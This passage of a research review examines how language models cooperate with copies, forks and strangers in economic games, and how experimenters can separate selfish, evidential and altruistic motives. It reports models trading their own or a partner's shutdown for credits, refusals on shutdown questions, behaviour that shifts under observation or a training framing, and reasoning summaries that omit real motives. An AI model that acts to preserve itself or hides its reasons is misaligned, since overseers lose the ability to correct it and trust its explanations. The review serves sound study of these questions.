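The larger group also changed the game, so this result doesn't establish that a model cooperates more when it really is playing with itself. The pool still multiplied contributions by 1.6, but with more players sharing the pool, each point returned only 0.4 to the contributor. Models also couldn't see what any single partner had given. Together, the three experiments show that naming a model can change its contributions, but they don't show a consistent direction and are weak evidence that models favour themselves.

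### Continuations, forks and strangers

With copies, an experimenter can go further and change how close the partner is to the model. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, put GPT Sol 5.6, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 in a fictional environment where model instances earn credits by completing tasks. Each instance pays 10 credits a round for its upkeep, and the platform shuts it down for good if its balance falls below zero. The model chooses between two packages, each of which sets the tasks and pay for itself and for one other instance. The prompt described that instance in one of seven ways:

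- the model's own *continuation*, with the same weights (the learned parameters that determine how a model responds) and the same context window (the text it is working from)
- a *fork* of the model, with the same weights and the same context window
- another instance of the same model, with a different history
- a different model with a different history
- a different model that has similar goals and would spend its credits in a similar way
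- a different model with similar capabilities
- a model from an unknown family that has mostly spent its spare resources on playing video games

The other instance has no say in the choice and, in the standard version, does not find out about it, so the setup is not a social dilemma. This helps separate expectations from concern, because the model has no cooperative or uncooperative move to predict. Expectations can still matter, since a model may want credits to go to a partner it expects to use them well.

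The descriptions of the continuation and the fork differ only in the words "your own continuation" and "a fork of you". Two instances with the same weights and context should have the same goals and behave in the same way, so they should be equally useful to the model. Perrault and Wilder argue that if the model treats them differently, the reason must be how much it values each partner for its own sake. They add that equal treatment would prove nothing, because the model may value both partners equally.

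They offered four kinds of choice:

- **Credits:** the partner receives 40 credits, or the model receives some other amount. The experimenters varied this amount until the model chose each option half the time. If that happens at 40, the model values the partner's credits as highly as its own.
- **Own shutdown:** the model has 9 credits. It can take 1 more and survive, or let the partner receive 10,000 and be shut down.
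- **Partner's shutdown:** the partner has 9 credits. The model can let it have the 1 credit it needs, or take 100 for itself.
- **Tasks:** both receive equal pay, but the model can give up some of the tasks it prefers so that the partner gets more of them.

GPT Sol 5.6 valued credits for its continuation, its fork and a model with similar goals as highly as its own, and credits for other partners less. But its continuation was the only partner for which it usually let itself be shut down, and it almost never did so for its fork. It often let its continuation be shut down when it would itself gain 100 credits, so with a continuation it acted as if only the total number of credits mattered. It was also most willing to give up preferred tasks for its continuation, though it did so only about half the time.

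Perrault and Wilder conclude that GPT Sol 5.6 has some concern for partners it sees as close enough to itself. But the word "continuation" may do more than signal closeness. The rules at the top of every prompt say that the model may share a package with "your own continuation", and they don't mention forks. A model could easily take its continuation to be itself in the next round. It would then give up nothing by ending the current instance, since the 10,000 credits would still be its own. On this reading, the result shows which instances the model counts as itself rather than how much it cares about others.

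The standard prompt also contradicts itself. It says that both the continuation and the fork have the model's context "including your present choice", then says that the other instance will not receive the model's decision. The contradiction is the same in both descriptions, so it doesn't explain why GPT Sol 5.6 treated them differently, but it makes comparisons with the other five descriptions harder to interpret.

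Another version of the prompt told the model that future partners could see its choices. GPT Sol 5.6 then valued its partners' credits more and gave up more preferred tasks, which suggests that part of its generosity depends on reputation. It did not become more willing to be shut down for a partner, or less willing to let a partner be shut down.

GLM 5.3's behavior was broadly similar. It put some value on keeping every kind of partner running, whether its choices were public or private, but when they were public, it gave less similar partners more credits and preferred tasks.

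Claude Fable 5.1, by contrast, valued almost every partner's credits as highly as its own, let itself be shut down to benefit the partner, refused to let partners be shut down for its own gain, and nearly always accepted worse tasks to improve theirs. Making its choices public changed little. Perrault and Wilder conclude that its cooperation mostly doesn't depend on what it stands to gain. The main exception was the partner that played video games, which Claude Fable 5.1 was more willing to let the platform shut down. When choices were public and the partner was its own continuation, the model refused to answer 43 of 48 requests about its own shutdown, so that estimate is very weak.

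A third version of the prompt described the task as a simulated evaluation used in training, with the model's average credits as its reward. GPT Sol 5.6 and GLM 5.3 became much less generous, and the stated reward seems to have affected them much like an instruction to maximise points. Claude Fable 5.1 began to value credits for its continuation and its fork more than credits for other partners, which may reflect the separate kind of reasoning about copies that Kundu and colleagues study.

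The models' own explanations don't reliably show why the partner mattered. Perrault and Wilder compared the reasoning texts with the choices and found that several changes in GPT Sol 5.6's behaviour barely appeared in the summaries of its reasoning. GLM 5.3, whose full reasoning is visible, usually stated the relevant motive when its choices changed. But it treated the video-game player differently in the task choices without clearly giving the gaming as the reason.

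The credit choices also give a rough prediction for the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used, where cooperating takes 1 point from a player and gives its partner 2. A player that values its partner's points more than half as much as its own should cooperate there, whatever it expects the partner to do. At the values that Perrault and Wilder measured, Claude Fable 5.1 would cooperate unconditionally with almost everyone. GPT Sol 5.6 would do so with its continuation, its fork and models that share its goals, but might free-ride on some of the others. An experimenter who saw only that GPT Sol 5.6's choices changed with the description of its partner could easily mistake this for conditional cooperation, even though the choices wouldn't depend on whether it expected the partner to cooperate.

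## Why cooperating with a copy is a different case

In Perrault and Wilder's experiment, the other instance made no choice, so a model could not favour its copy in the hope that the copy would do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players choose, and a model may reasonably expect a copy facing the same prompt to make the same choice it does. This can give even a purely selfish model a reason to cooperate.

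A stated record and a copy description therefore change different beliefs. "Your partner cooperated in 90% of its past games" raises the chance that the partner will cooperate, and that chance is the same whether the model cooperates or defects. "Your partner is a copy of you" suggests that the partner will make the same move as the model. A model may be confident of this and still have no idea whether its copy will cooperate. The belief b, so far a single number, now has to be two numbers, one for what the model expects of its partner if the model itself cooperates and one for what it expects if it defects.

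### Two ways to count the consequences

Philosophers disagree about whether a likely match is a reason to cooperate. Under *causal decision theory*, an agent should judge an action by what it causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* says that a good decision aims at a good outcome, not at mere signs of one. The players in a prisoner's dilemma can't affect each other's moves, so the model's choice doesn't change how likely its partner is to cooperate. On this view, defection remains dominant even when the partner is a copy.

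*Evidential decision theory* tells an agent to judge an action by what it could expect if it learned that it had taken that action. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a post about training a model against copies of itself, gives the argument in one line: "If I Cooperate, that's evidence that we typically Cooperate". Write p₁ for the chance that the partner cooperates if the model cooperates, and p₂ for the chance that it cooperates if the model defects. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the expected points are:

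cooperating: 2p₁

defecting: 1 + 2p₂

For a selfish evidential reasoner, cooperating is better when p₁ − p₂ is above 0.5, so the partner's overall cooperativeness doesn't matter. A better record gives this reasoner no reason to cooperate because it raises both chances by the same amount, but describing the partner as a copy widens the gap between them.

Converting a similarity percentage into a gap requires an assumption about what the partner does when it doesn't match the model. Suppose it copies the model's move with probability s and otherwise defects. Cooperating then yields an expected 2s points and defecting yields 1, so cooperating is better when s exceeds 0.5. At 80% similarity, the expected scores are 1.6 and 1. If the partner cooperates at some fixed rate when it isn't copying, both scores rise by the same amount and the threshold stays at 0.5. But if it does the opposite of the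 model whenever it isn't copying, defecting yields s + 3(1 − s) = 3 − 2s, and the threshold rises to 0.75. A model told that its partner is 60% similar could therefore defensibly cooperate or defect, depending on which assumption it makes.

The four-player public goods game from 2001 has the same threshold. A player who contributes a token loses 0.6 tokens. If each of the other three players matches the contribution with probability s, their tokens return 3 × 0.4 × s = 1.2s to the player on average, which exceeds 0.6 when s is above 0.5.

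A model and its exact copy can make different moves because models generate their replies partly at random. A model that cooperates in 70% of its replies would make the same move as its copy in only 58% of games (0.7² + 0.3²). The model's choice is evidence about its copy's choice only because the model has no advance information about how often it cooperates.

### A free rider that cooperates with its copy

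A model that cares only about its own points and reasons evidentially cooperates with a copy of itself, because its own choice is evidence about the copy's. If the same model is told what an unrelated partner has already done, it defects whether that partner cooperated or defected, because its choice is no longer evidence about the partner's. Its schedule is therefore all zeros, which makes it a free rider even though it cooperates with its copy.

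An experimenter who ran only the identity test would easily make the mistake of concluding that the model expects more cooperation from its copy and reciprocates. Cooperation would jump from 0% to 100% when "another AI model" became "a copy of you". The model's stated prediction would also support that conclusion, since a model that has decided to cooperate will predict that its copy cooperates too.

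The contribution schedule protects against this mistake only if the other players are not copies as well. In the 2001 procedure, a die picks one of the four members to contribute according to their table. If all four are copies that fill in the same table, then when the model adds one token to the row that will apply, the others do too. With probability 1/4 the die picks the model itself, which loses 0.6 tokens. With probability 3/4 it picks a copy, and the model gains 0.4 tokens from the copy's extra contribution. The model gains 0.15 tokens on average, so a selfish evidential reasoner would enter 20 in every row. To measure willingness to cooperate with the schedule, the researcher should describe the other players as independent of the model.

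### Nine models and a percentage of similarity

Kundu and colleagues tested how models respond to a *similarity signal*, a statement of how similarly the model and its partner make decisions. They used the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, labelled the actions A0 and A1, and asked each model for its probability of choosing each action. They varied the stated similarity from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points and took ten samples at each level. They told every model to maximise its own points and that the other player saw the same information.

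The wording took several attempts. At first the prompt described similarity only as "you are X% similar to your opponent", and the models' reasoning showed that they interpreted this in at least three incompatible ways: as a vague resemblance in style or values, as a chance that the two answers were correlated, and as a chance that both came from the same distribution. In the final version, the percentage describes how similarly the two agents "reason and come to conclusions when facing the same strategic problem". The prompt still doesn't specify what a dissimilar partner does, so each model has to make its own assumption.

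Without any mention of similarity, every model except the old GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With the signal, they divided as follows.

| Models | Response as stated similarity rises from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | From full defection to full cooperation, reached at 60% to 80% similarity |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Defects at every level |
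| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% cooperation at 80% similarity, then falls back to zero |
| GPT-4o | Mixes the two actions throughout, with a slow rise |

Ten samples give only a rough estimate of an intermediate rate. The standard error of Haiku's 70% is about 15 percentage points. But the move from 0% to 100% in six models is far too large to be noise.

Kundu and colleagues then multiplied every payoff by 3 or by 10, which made no qualitative difference, as expected from the calculation above. Next they raised the amount a cooperator gives the partner from 2 points to 5, and then to 9 or 10, depending on how one describes the change. The cooperator still gave up 1 point. Two cooperators earn 5 points each after the first increase and 10 each after the second.

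(This report uses 10, the figure in the paper's appendix, although a caption implies 9.) The threshold then falls to 20% and 10% similarity. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma shifted accordingly, and almost always cooperated once similarity reached a point between 10% and 30%. When the prompt ranked the outcomes without giving numbers, the models usually assumed the standard payoffs and calculated with those.

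More reasoning also brought Gemini closer to the formula. At the highest effort setting, it defected below 50% similarity, was indifferent at 50% and cooperated above that.

These results show that several models weigh similarity against payoffs, but not that they do so selfishly. Suppose a player values its partner's points in proportion to their similarity, s, without reasoning evidentially. A point for an 80% similar partner is then worth 0.8 of its own. If the player loses 1 point by cooperating and the partner gains 2, the player cooperates when 2s exceeds 1. When the partner gains 5 or 10 points instead, the player cooperates when 5s or 10s exceeds 1. The similarity thresholds are 50%, 20% and 10%, the same as for the selfish evidential reasoner. Changing the payoffs therefore can't distinguish the two players if the player's loss and the partner's gain from cooperation stay constant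 within each game.

### What the reasoning texts show about motive

The models' reasoning texts point towards the selfish explanation. Kundu and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, check each text for 17 kinds of justification. Maximising one's own payoff was important for every model at every level of similarity, while concern for the players' combined payoff was mostly absent. "Superrationality" became steadily more common as similarity rose, and appeared in up to 96% of texts. This is the argument that players who are alike will reach the same decision, and should therefore pick the action that is best if everyone picks it.

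Some texts include the calculation. At 40% similarity, Qwen compared 0.8 points for cooperating with 1 for defecting, derived the condition for cooperating (2S > 1, where S is the similarity) and defected. At 60%, Gemini found that cooperating was worth 0.2 points more, whatever an independent partner would do, and cooperated. At exactly 50%, Kimi took the tie as permission to cooperate in one reply, but defected in another because defecting was safer if the similarity figure was slightly off.

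The prompt told the models to maximise their own points, so the texts are good evidence that these models *can* cooperate with a similar partner for selfish reasons, but weaker evidence that they have no other reason to do so.

Gemini and GPT 5.4 mini were both pursuing their own points, so GPT's defection is not a sign of greater selfishness. They differed in what they counted as a consequence of their choice. In one reply at 100% similarity, GPT noted that defecting earns more against either move and concluded that "since both players reason the same way", both would defect. It accepted that the moves would match, but it chose to defect by dominance first and used the match only to predict the result.

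Haiku's cooperation may rise and then fall because it mixes the two approaches. In one reply at 80% similarity, it valued cooperating at 1.6 points and defecting at 1.4. Those values assume that the partner makes the same choice 80% of the time and the opposite choice otherwise. Under that assumption, cooperating scores higher only above 75% similarity. At 100%, Haiku argued that two identical reasoners would both recognise defection as dominant. Perhaps it calculates expected points when the percentage is below 100, but reasons that both players will find the textbook answer when similarity is perfect. A few replies can't establish this, and the pattern also depends on the prompt's wording. When the prompt named a test on which the similarity score was based, Haiku's cooperation rose steadily and stayed high from 60% upwards.

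Kundu and colleagues turn the models' reasoning into a solution concept, the *similarity equilibrium*. All players start with the same strategy, and one considers switching, assuming that each other player will make the same switch with probability b and otherwise keep the original strategy. The strategy is an equilibrium if no switch would benefit that player. At b = 0 this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone. At b = 1 the players are exact copies, so an equilibrium strategy is one that is best for all of them when they all use it. In the 3, 2, 1, 0 game, mutual defection is the only equilibrium below b = 0.5, and mutual cooperation is the only one above it.

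The concept describes behaviour less well in groups. In a three-player public goods game, the threshold is again 50%, but only Gemini contributed at high rates from 60% similarity. DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Haiku stopped contributing altogether. Kundu and colleagues note that at 50% similarity there is only a 25% chance that both other players will contribute, but a contributor also benefits when just one of them does, and their formula includes this. The models seem to have had more difficulty with the larger calculation, or to have acted more cautiously.

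### When the similarity means nothing

A similarity signal should matter only if it is evidence about the partner's choice. To test this, Kundu and colleagues told five of the models that the score came from one of ten sources. Seven were published tests on subjects ranging from moral dilemmas to career interests, and one was the similarity game itself. The other two were sequences of coin tosses and die rolls that an outside process had generated and assigned to each agent, so matching sequences were not evidence of how either agent decides.

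Gemini and Haiku responded to the random scores much as they did to the other scores. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly treated them as noise, but when the score reached 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. GPT 5.4 mini defected as before. Kundu and colleagues compare the response at 100% to superstition and note that people are also more helpful to strangers who share their birthday.

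The prompt is partly responsible. After naming the source, it still described the other agent's decision-making as X% similar to the model's own, and presented this figure as a measure of how similarly the two reasoned about the same strategic problem. When the source was coin tosses, that claim contradicted the description of the source. A model that cooperated may have acted on the explicit claim rather than on the information about the coins. A cleaner control would report only that the two sequences matched in X% of places.

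Other results raise the same doubt about whether models respond to evidence of similarity or just to the word. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when the prompt said only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. When Kundu and colleagues described the same scores as percentages of *difference*, Gemma stopped cooperating except at 0% different, and Haiku defected at every score. Models should treat a partner that is 20% different the same as one that is 80% similar. Gemini passed this test but failed the one with the coins.

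Scores from real answers can mislead too. When Kundu and colleagues compared the five models' actual responses, the pairs scored between 62% and 99% on every test except a set of very hard academic questions. One of the five, GPT 5.4 mini, never cooperates, so a partner that trusted such a score and cooperated with the model would earn nothing.

### Shared reasoning or shared identity

Telling a model that its partner is "a copy of you" identifies the partner and also implies that the partner's choices will correlate with the model's own. Za, Panos and Čuhel (2026), in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, separated the two in a study of seven frontier models and more than 200,000 decisions. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy, so their apparent response to recognising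 themselves was a response to the expected match in choices.

If models favoured copies simply because they are copies, the correlated copy should have received more cooperation than the other partner. The comparison is most convincing where cooperation with both partners is well below 100%, because near 100% there is little room for a difference. It also doesn't show whether a model would favour a copy whose choice is *not* correlated with its own.

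The finding may help explain why Long and Teplica saw no consistent effect of naming the model as its own partner. They didn't specify how closely the partner's choices would match the model's.

Za and colleagues also report that identical instructions to be "rational" made some model families cooperate more and others less. This may be because "rational" has no agreed meaning when the partner is a copy. A causal reasoner would take it to mean defecting, while an evidential reasoner would take it to mean cooperating.

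Models can also infer similarity without being told. Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, found that agents that plan ahead settle into stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas. In their account, an agent infers from its partner's behaviour whether the two are similar, then treats its own inclination to cooperate as evidence that a similar partner will cooperate too. In experiments that describe a partner's record, a detailed history of moves that look like the model's own may therefore also signal similarity, so it is safer to give only the partner's cooperation rate.

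Training can change how a model treats copies without necessarily changing how much it values them. The researchers had Kimi K2.6 play prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself and rewarded each reply by how well it scored against other replies to the same prompt. A defector scores more than a cooperator against any given mixture of replies, so training favoured defection. Afterwards, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to say that causal decision theory is correct. On 130 decision theory questions, 24 of its answers moved from the evidential to the causal side and 2 moved the other way. An experimenter who saw only the new defections might conclude that Kimi had become less generous and miss that its view of what its choice could achieve had changed.

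### Fixing the partner's move

The selfish and unselfish explanations predict different choices once the model knows what the copy has done. *cooperation without kindness or strategy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a thought experiment in which you play one round against your perfect clone and learn that it has already cooperated. Defecting now earns you 3 points and cooperating earns you 2. You can no longer cooperate in the hope that the clone will do the same, so if you still cooperate, you must have some reason beyond your own points, such as counting the clone's outcomes as your own.

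An experimenter can run this on a model by stating the partner's move as a settled fact and changing only who the partner is:

- "The other player is a copy of you. It has already chosen A0, and its choice cannot change."
- "The other player is a different AI model. It has already chosen A0, and its choice cannot change."

Two more prompts replace A0 with A1, the uncooperative move, and another two leave the partner's move open. Each prompt needs its own conversation and should not give the model a goal. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the motives predict the following choices.

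| Motive | Copy, move open | Copy has cooperated | Copy has defected | Different model has cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own points, causal reasoning | Defects | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| Own points, evidential reasoning | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| Values a copy's points at more than half its own, but not a stranger's | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
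| Conditional cooperator | Cooperates if it expects the copy to | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |

The fixed moves can separate the last three rows, which the open move alone can't do. Comparing a copy with a different model when both have cooperated shows whether the partner's identity matters when there is nothing left to predict.

A selfish agent could still cooperate with a copy if it follows *functional decision theory*, which tells an agent to choose as if it were settling the output of the reasoning it shares with its copies. If the copy cooperated because it foresaw how the model would respond, such an agent may cooperate in return, since a policy of defecting would have led the copy to defect. This is a practical concern because the post about Kimi reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory as the correct theory in 100 out of 100 replies.

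Experimenters can avoid this problem by telling the model that a die chose the copy's move. The move then reflects nobody's reasoning, and the model's policy could not have influenced it. But cooperation chosen by a die is not a kindness, so a model that wants to return a favour may defect too. Running both versions helps identify the motive. If a model cooperates after a deliberate move but not after a die roll, it is returning a favour or following a shared policy. If it cooperates with its copy in both versions and with a different model in neither, it values the copy itself.

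Ten replies per prompt would be too few for these comparisons. If two prompts both produce cooperation about half the time, the difference between them has a standard error of 22 percentage points with ten replies each and 7 points with a hundred. But a small sample should be enough for the six models that cooperated fully at high similarity. If their reasoning texts are a fair guide to their motives, their cooperation should fall from nearly 100% to nearly zero once the prompt states what the copy has done.

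## Checking whether stated predictions move

If a prompt states the partner's move as a fact, the model has nothing to predict. A past record or an identity only gives the model evidence about the move, and the experimenter can't tell how the model used that evidence without asking it. If a model defects against both a partner who cooperated 90% of the time and one who cooperated 10% of the time, it may be unwilling to cooperate with either, or it may have ignored the records and expected both to defect. Its stated predictions help distinguish these explanations.

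### How to ask

The question should ask for a percentage. A model that can answer only "cooperate" or "defect" will give the same answer whether it thinks cooperation is 55% or 95% likely, so a large change in belief could go unnoticed. Free-text answers must first be converted into numbers. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), for example, models often named several moves that an opponent might make, and a judge weighted these moves using the models' own phrases about how likely each was.

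A rating scale can show that a prediction moved, but not always by how much. De Melo and colleagues asked their models how likely the partner was to cooperate in the next round, on a scale from −50 (likely to defect) to 50 (likely to cooperate). An answer of 25 doesn't necessarily mean a 75% chance of cooperation, so asking for a probability from 0% to 100% is better for any later calculation.

In a public goods game, the experimenter asks the model how many tokens the others will give on average. Asking for the probability of each possible average also helps, because an answer of "10" could come from a confident prediction that everyone will give 10 or from a prediction that averages of 0 and 20 are equally likely. When the partner is a copy of the model, the experimenter needs two predictions, one for each move the model could make.

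Experimenters often pay people for accurate predictions. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) paid three experimental money units for an exact guess of the others' average contribution, two for a guess that was one token off and one for a guess that was two off. They kept these payments small to discourage hedging. Someone who has contributed all 20 tokens does badly if the others give nothing, but can offset some of that loss by predicting a low average and collecting the bonus if the prediction is right. A model receives no money, but promising it points for accuracy could also tempt it to hedge. It is simpler to ask for its best estimate without offering points.

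The experimenter also has to decide when to ask, and each arrangement has a drawback.

| Arrangement | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Prediction, then choice, in one conversation | The question may change the choice |
| Choice, then prediction, in one conversation | The model may give a prediction that justifies its choice |
| Prediction and choice in separate conversations | The experimenter can't match a particular prediction to a particular choice |

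It is usually best to ask a model for its choice and its prediction in two fresh conversations with the same partner description, so that neither answer can influence the other. The drawback is that the experimenter can't pair each choice with a prediction, which matters most when the replies vary. If a model cooperates in half of its replies and predicts cooperation in half, the experimenter can't tell whether it cooperates in the runs where it expects cooperation. A smaller set of runs with both questions in one conversation can help with this.

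*Instrumenting Failure* (2026), a study of card and board games with hidden information, uses a version of this design. After the model acts, it states its belief in a separate call that doesn't show the action. But the belief prompt describes an opponent that nobody can exploit, while the action prompt doesn't describe the opponent, so the model may have had a different opponent in mind for each. In an experiment on partner descriptions, both prompts should describe the partner in the same words.

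### When asking changes the choice

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues found that asking a model for a prediction can change how it plays. They had GPT-4 play ten rounds of a coordination game in which two players earn points only if they pick the same option, but each prefers a different one. The scripted partner alternated between the two options. GPT-4 kept picking its own favourite, so the two could match only every other round.

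When asked to predict the partner's next move, GPT-4 did so correctly from round 5 onwards. When shown the same kind of game between two other players, it predicted correctly from round 3. When asked to predict the partner's move before making its own, it began to alternate with the partner from round 6.

GPT-4 appeared able to coordinate with this partner only when it was asked for a prediction before choosing. It had to answer in a single token, with no room to reason, so the question may have made it consider the partner for the first time. Current reasoning models often consider their partner without being asked, so the question may affect them less. An experimenter can check whether the question changes a model's choices by also running the game without it.

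GPT-4 makes different predictions as a player than as an observer, so a prompt that asks only for a prediction should still tell the model that it is one of the players, because it will choose as a player.

Even a selfish player should change its move in a coordination game when its prediction changes, but it has no reason to do so in a one-shot linear dilemma against an independent partner. If asking a model for a prediction makes it cooperate more in such a dilemma, the question has not simply helped it earn more. It may have drawn the model's attention to the partner's interests, for example. The model's choices after the question then don't reliably show what it would do without being asked.

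### Four possible results

Once the experimenter has predictions and choices under two partner descriptions, there are four possible results.

| Stated prediction | Choice | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes in the same direction | Conditional cooperation, if the description doesn't affect the choice in some other way |
| Changes | Stays the same | A choice that doesn't depend on expected cooperation, like a free rider's or an unconditional cooperator's |
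| Stays the same | Changes | An effect of the description that doesn't work through the prediction |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | Nothing about motive, because the description didn't change the belief |

The level of the predictions matters as well as how much they change. Suppose giving the partner a better record raises a model's prediction of cooperation from 5% to 25%, and the model defects both times. A conditional cooperator might do the same, since it still expects the partner to defect. Defection is good evidence of free riding only if the model expects a high level of cooperation. Similarly, a model that cooperates in every condition looks like an unconditional cooperator only if it expects defection in some of them.

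When the choice changes but the prediction doesn't, the model may be reacting to praise or blame in the description, or may give more weight to the interests of one kind of partner than another. The question may also have failed to capture what the model expected. Stated answers can miss information that Sobotka and colleagues could read from a model's activations, so something inside the model may have changed even if its stated prediction didn't.

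When neither the model's stated prediction nor its cooperation changes, the experimenter should improve the partner description before drawing any conclusion. A record of 100 games may change the prediction even if a record of 5 did not.

Establishing that a choice stayed the same also takes many replies. A model that cooperates in 0 of 10 runs could still have a true cooperation rate of about 25%. If it cooperates in 0 of 10 runs under both descriptions, a moderate difference between the two true rates could easily go unnoticed.

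Akata and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma suggests the second result, in which a model's predictions change without changing its choices. GPT-4 never cooperated again with a partner that defected in the first round and cooperated from then on. To find out whether it had misread the partner, the researchers told it in advance that the partner would defect once and then always cooperate. GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds, which earned it the most points. Expecting defection therefore doesn't explain its choices, unless it disbelieved the prompt. It may have, since the researchers did not ask for its predictions in this version.

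### Expecting cooperation and defecting anyway

De Melo and colleagues did ask for predictions before each new round of their 20-round prisoner's dilemma, and reported the answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The last round is the most useful because no later round gives the model a selfish reason to cooperate. The table below covers that round for partners that played generously throughout and whose faces looked happy after mutual cooperation. Each measure has two columns, one for each reputation the researchers gave the partner at the start.

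| Player | Expected cooperation, good reputation | Expected cooperation, bad reputation | Cooperated, good reputation | Cooperated, bad reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.00 | 0.81 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.53 | 39 of 39 | 11 of 39 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.99 | 0.72 | 39 of 39 | 28 of 39 |
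| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 39 of 39 | 39 of 39 |
| People | 0.71 | 0.72 | 23 of 34 | 21 of 36 |

GPT-5.2 made the same choice even though its prediction changed a great deal. It defected against partners that it thought very likely to cooperate, so pessimism doesn't explain its defection. In the games not shown in the table, GPT-5.2 also defected in the last round with every other combination of reputation and face, which brings the total to 90 defections in 90 games with generous partners. It had often cooperated with the same partners earlier in the game, so it seems to cooperate for as long as that benefits it and then stop.

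In the earlier example, the player who dislikes unequal payoffs faces these same payoffs and cooperates once the chance that the partner cooperates exceeds 80%. If GPT-5.2's 0.88 can be read as a probability, that player would have cooperated where GPT-5.2 defected. GPT-5.2 could still have a weaker dislike of inequality, because defecting also earns more when the partner is likely to cooperate.

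Two details of the design limit the conclusion. De Melo and colleagues told the models, as they had told their human participants, that points would become tickets for a $30 lottery, and GPT-5.2 may have taken this as a reason to collect points. The reputation label may also not be the only cause of the fall in GPT-5.2's prediction. The model was slow to cooperate with partners that had a bad reputation, so by the last round it had probably seen them retaliate more often.

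Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated with generous partners in the last round, but it also expected them to cooperate, with average predictions between 0.77 and 0.98. These games alone don't show whether it would have cooperated with a partner it expected to defect. Its play against extortionate partners suggests it would not have, because de Melo and colleagues report that the reasoning models generally defected against those partners in the last round. A conditional cooperator would also do this, although Claude may also have been retaliating for 19 rounds of bad treatment.

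In Gemini 3 Flash, predictions and choices changed together. The model cooperated in at least eight of ten games whenever its average prediction was 0.89 or higher. When the partner had a bad reputation and a hostile face, the model's average prediction fell to 0.25 and it cooperated in none of the ten games. Across all nine combinations of reputation and face, average prediction and cooperation rate correlated at about 0.95. Each rate is imprecise because it comes from only ten games, but the overall pattern is clear.

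Of the older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash had the closest match between how often it cooperated and how often it expected its partner to. In eight of the nine combinations, its cooperation rate was within 7 percentage points of its average prediction. But the models made each prediction just before the next choice, so Gemini may simply have chosen the move that agreed with its prediction. Collecting predictions and choices in separate conversations would show whether the match persists.

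Claude 3.5 Sonnet's predictions and choices barely changed, so the reputation label doesn't test its motives. The same is true of the people, whose predictions after 19 rounds of generous play were almost identical for the two reputations.

Over all 20 rounds, the faces explained about 10% of the variation in the three reasoning models' predictions once the other factors were set aside, but only 0.3% of the variation in their choices. The faces evidently changed what the models predicted but had little effect on what they chose. Perhaps the predictions rarely changed enough to alter a decision that was already based on the partner's past moves.

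### Predictions that never reach the choice

If a model's choice doesn't follow its prediction, the model may be free riding, or it may be bad at using its predictions. Sobotka and colleagues found evidence of the latter in games where even a selfish player should respond to what it expects.

Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B played two-action games with randomly drawn payoffs, against opponents that chose each action with a fixed probability. For each game, the researchers read the model's belief about this probability from its activations and worked out which action would earn the most if the belief were correct. Always taking that action would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. The same was true of the beliefs the models stated in words.

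The 95% figure is less striking than it sounds, because even occasionally choosing the worse action against a fixed opponent lowers the expected payoff. A model that randomises a little will therefore almost always do worse than the best action. However, the result also held when Sobotka and colleagues counted only each model's most likely action, and the losses were large. Llama's play got it only 34% of the way from random choice to the best possible play. Choosing the best action given its belief would have closed 96% of the remaining gap.

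Part of the shortfall came from the labels. The models often chose the best action with a probability above 90% when it was labelled "A", but they were much less likely to choose it when it was labelled "B". Some of the rest could be strategic, because the models were told that players might adapt over the rounds, but not that their opponent never would.

Sobotka and colleagues also found a limited effect when they altered the models' activations to push them towards a different belief about the opponent. In the two-action games, this moved the models' choices in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. Writing the belief into the prompt changed the choices more, but didn't consistently lead to higher payoffs.

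The models in these experiments had to answer with a single letter, and the gap between beliefs and actions seems smaller in newer models. In GPT-5.4 mini, the gap largely closed in games with two actions but reappeared in games with three. A prisoner's dilemma has two actions, whereas a public goods game with 20 tokens has 21.

*Instrumenting Failure* shows why agreement between beliefs and actions has to be compared with chance. In a simple poker game, a random action was a best response to the stated belief half the time, so 50% agreement would be no evidence that a model acts on its beliefs. In situations where the models' actions responded to the state of the game, agreement was 19 percentage points above chance for a Qwen model and 17 above for a Mistral model, but 4 below for OLMo.

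An experimenter can test whether a model acts on its predictions by using the same partner descriptions in a coordination game, where a selfish player earns the most by matching the partner's move. Suppose the model's predictions follow the partner's record in both games. If its choices follow its predictions in the coordination game but not in the dilemma, it can act on its predictions and has some other reason to defect. If its choices don't follow its predictions in either game, as happened when GPT-4 faced the alternating partner, its choices in the dilemma are weak evidence about its willingness to cooperate.

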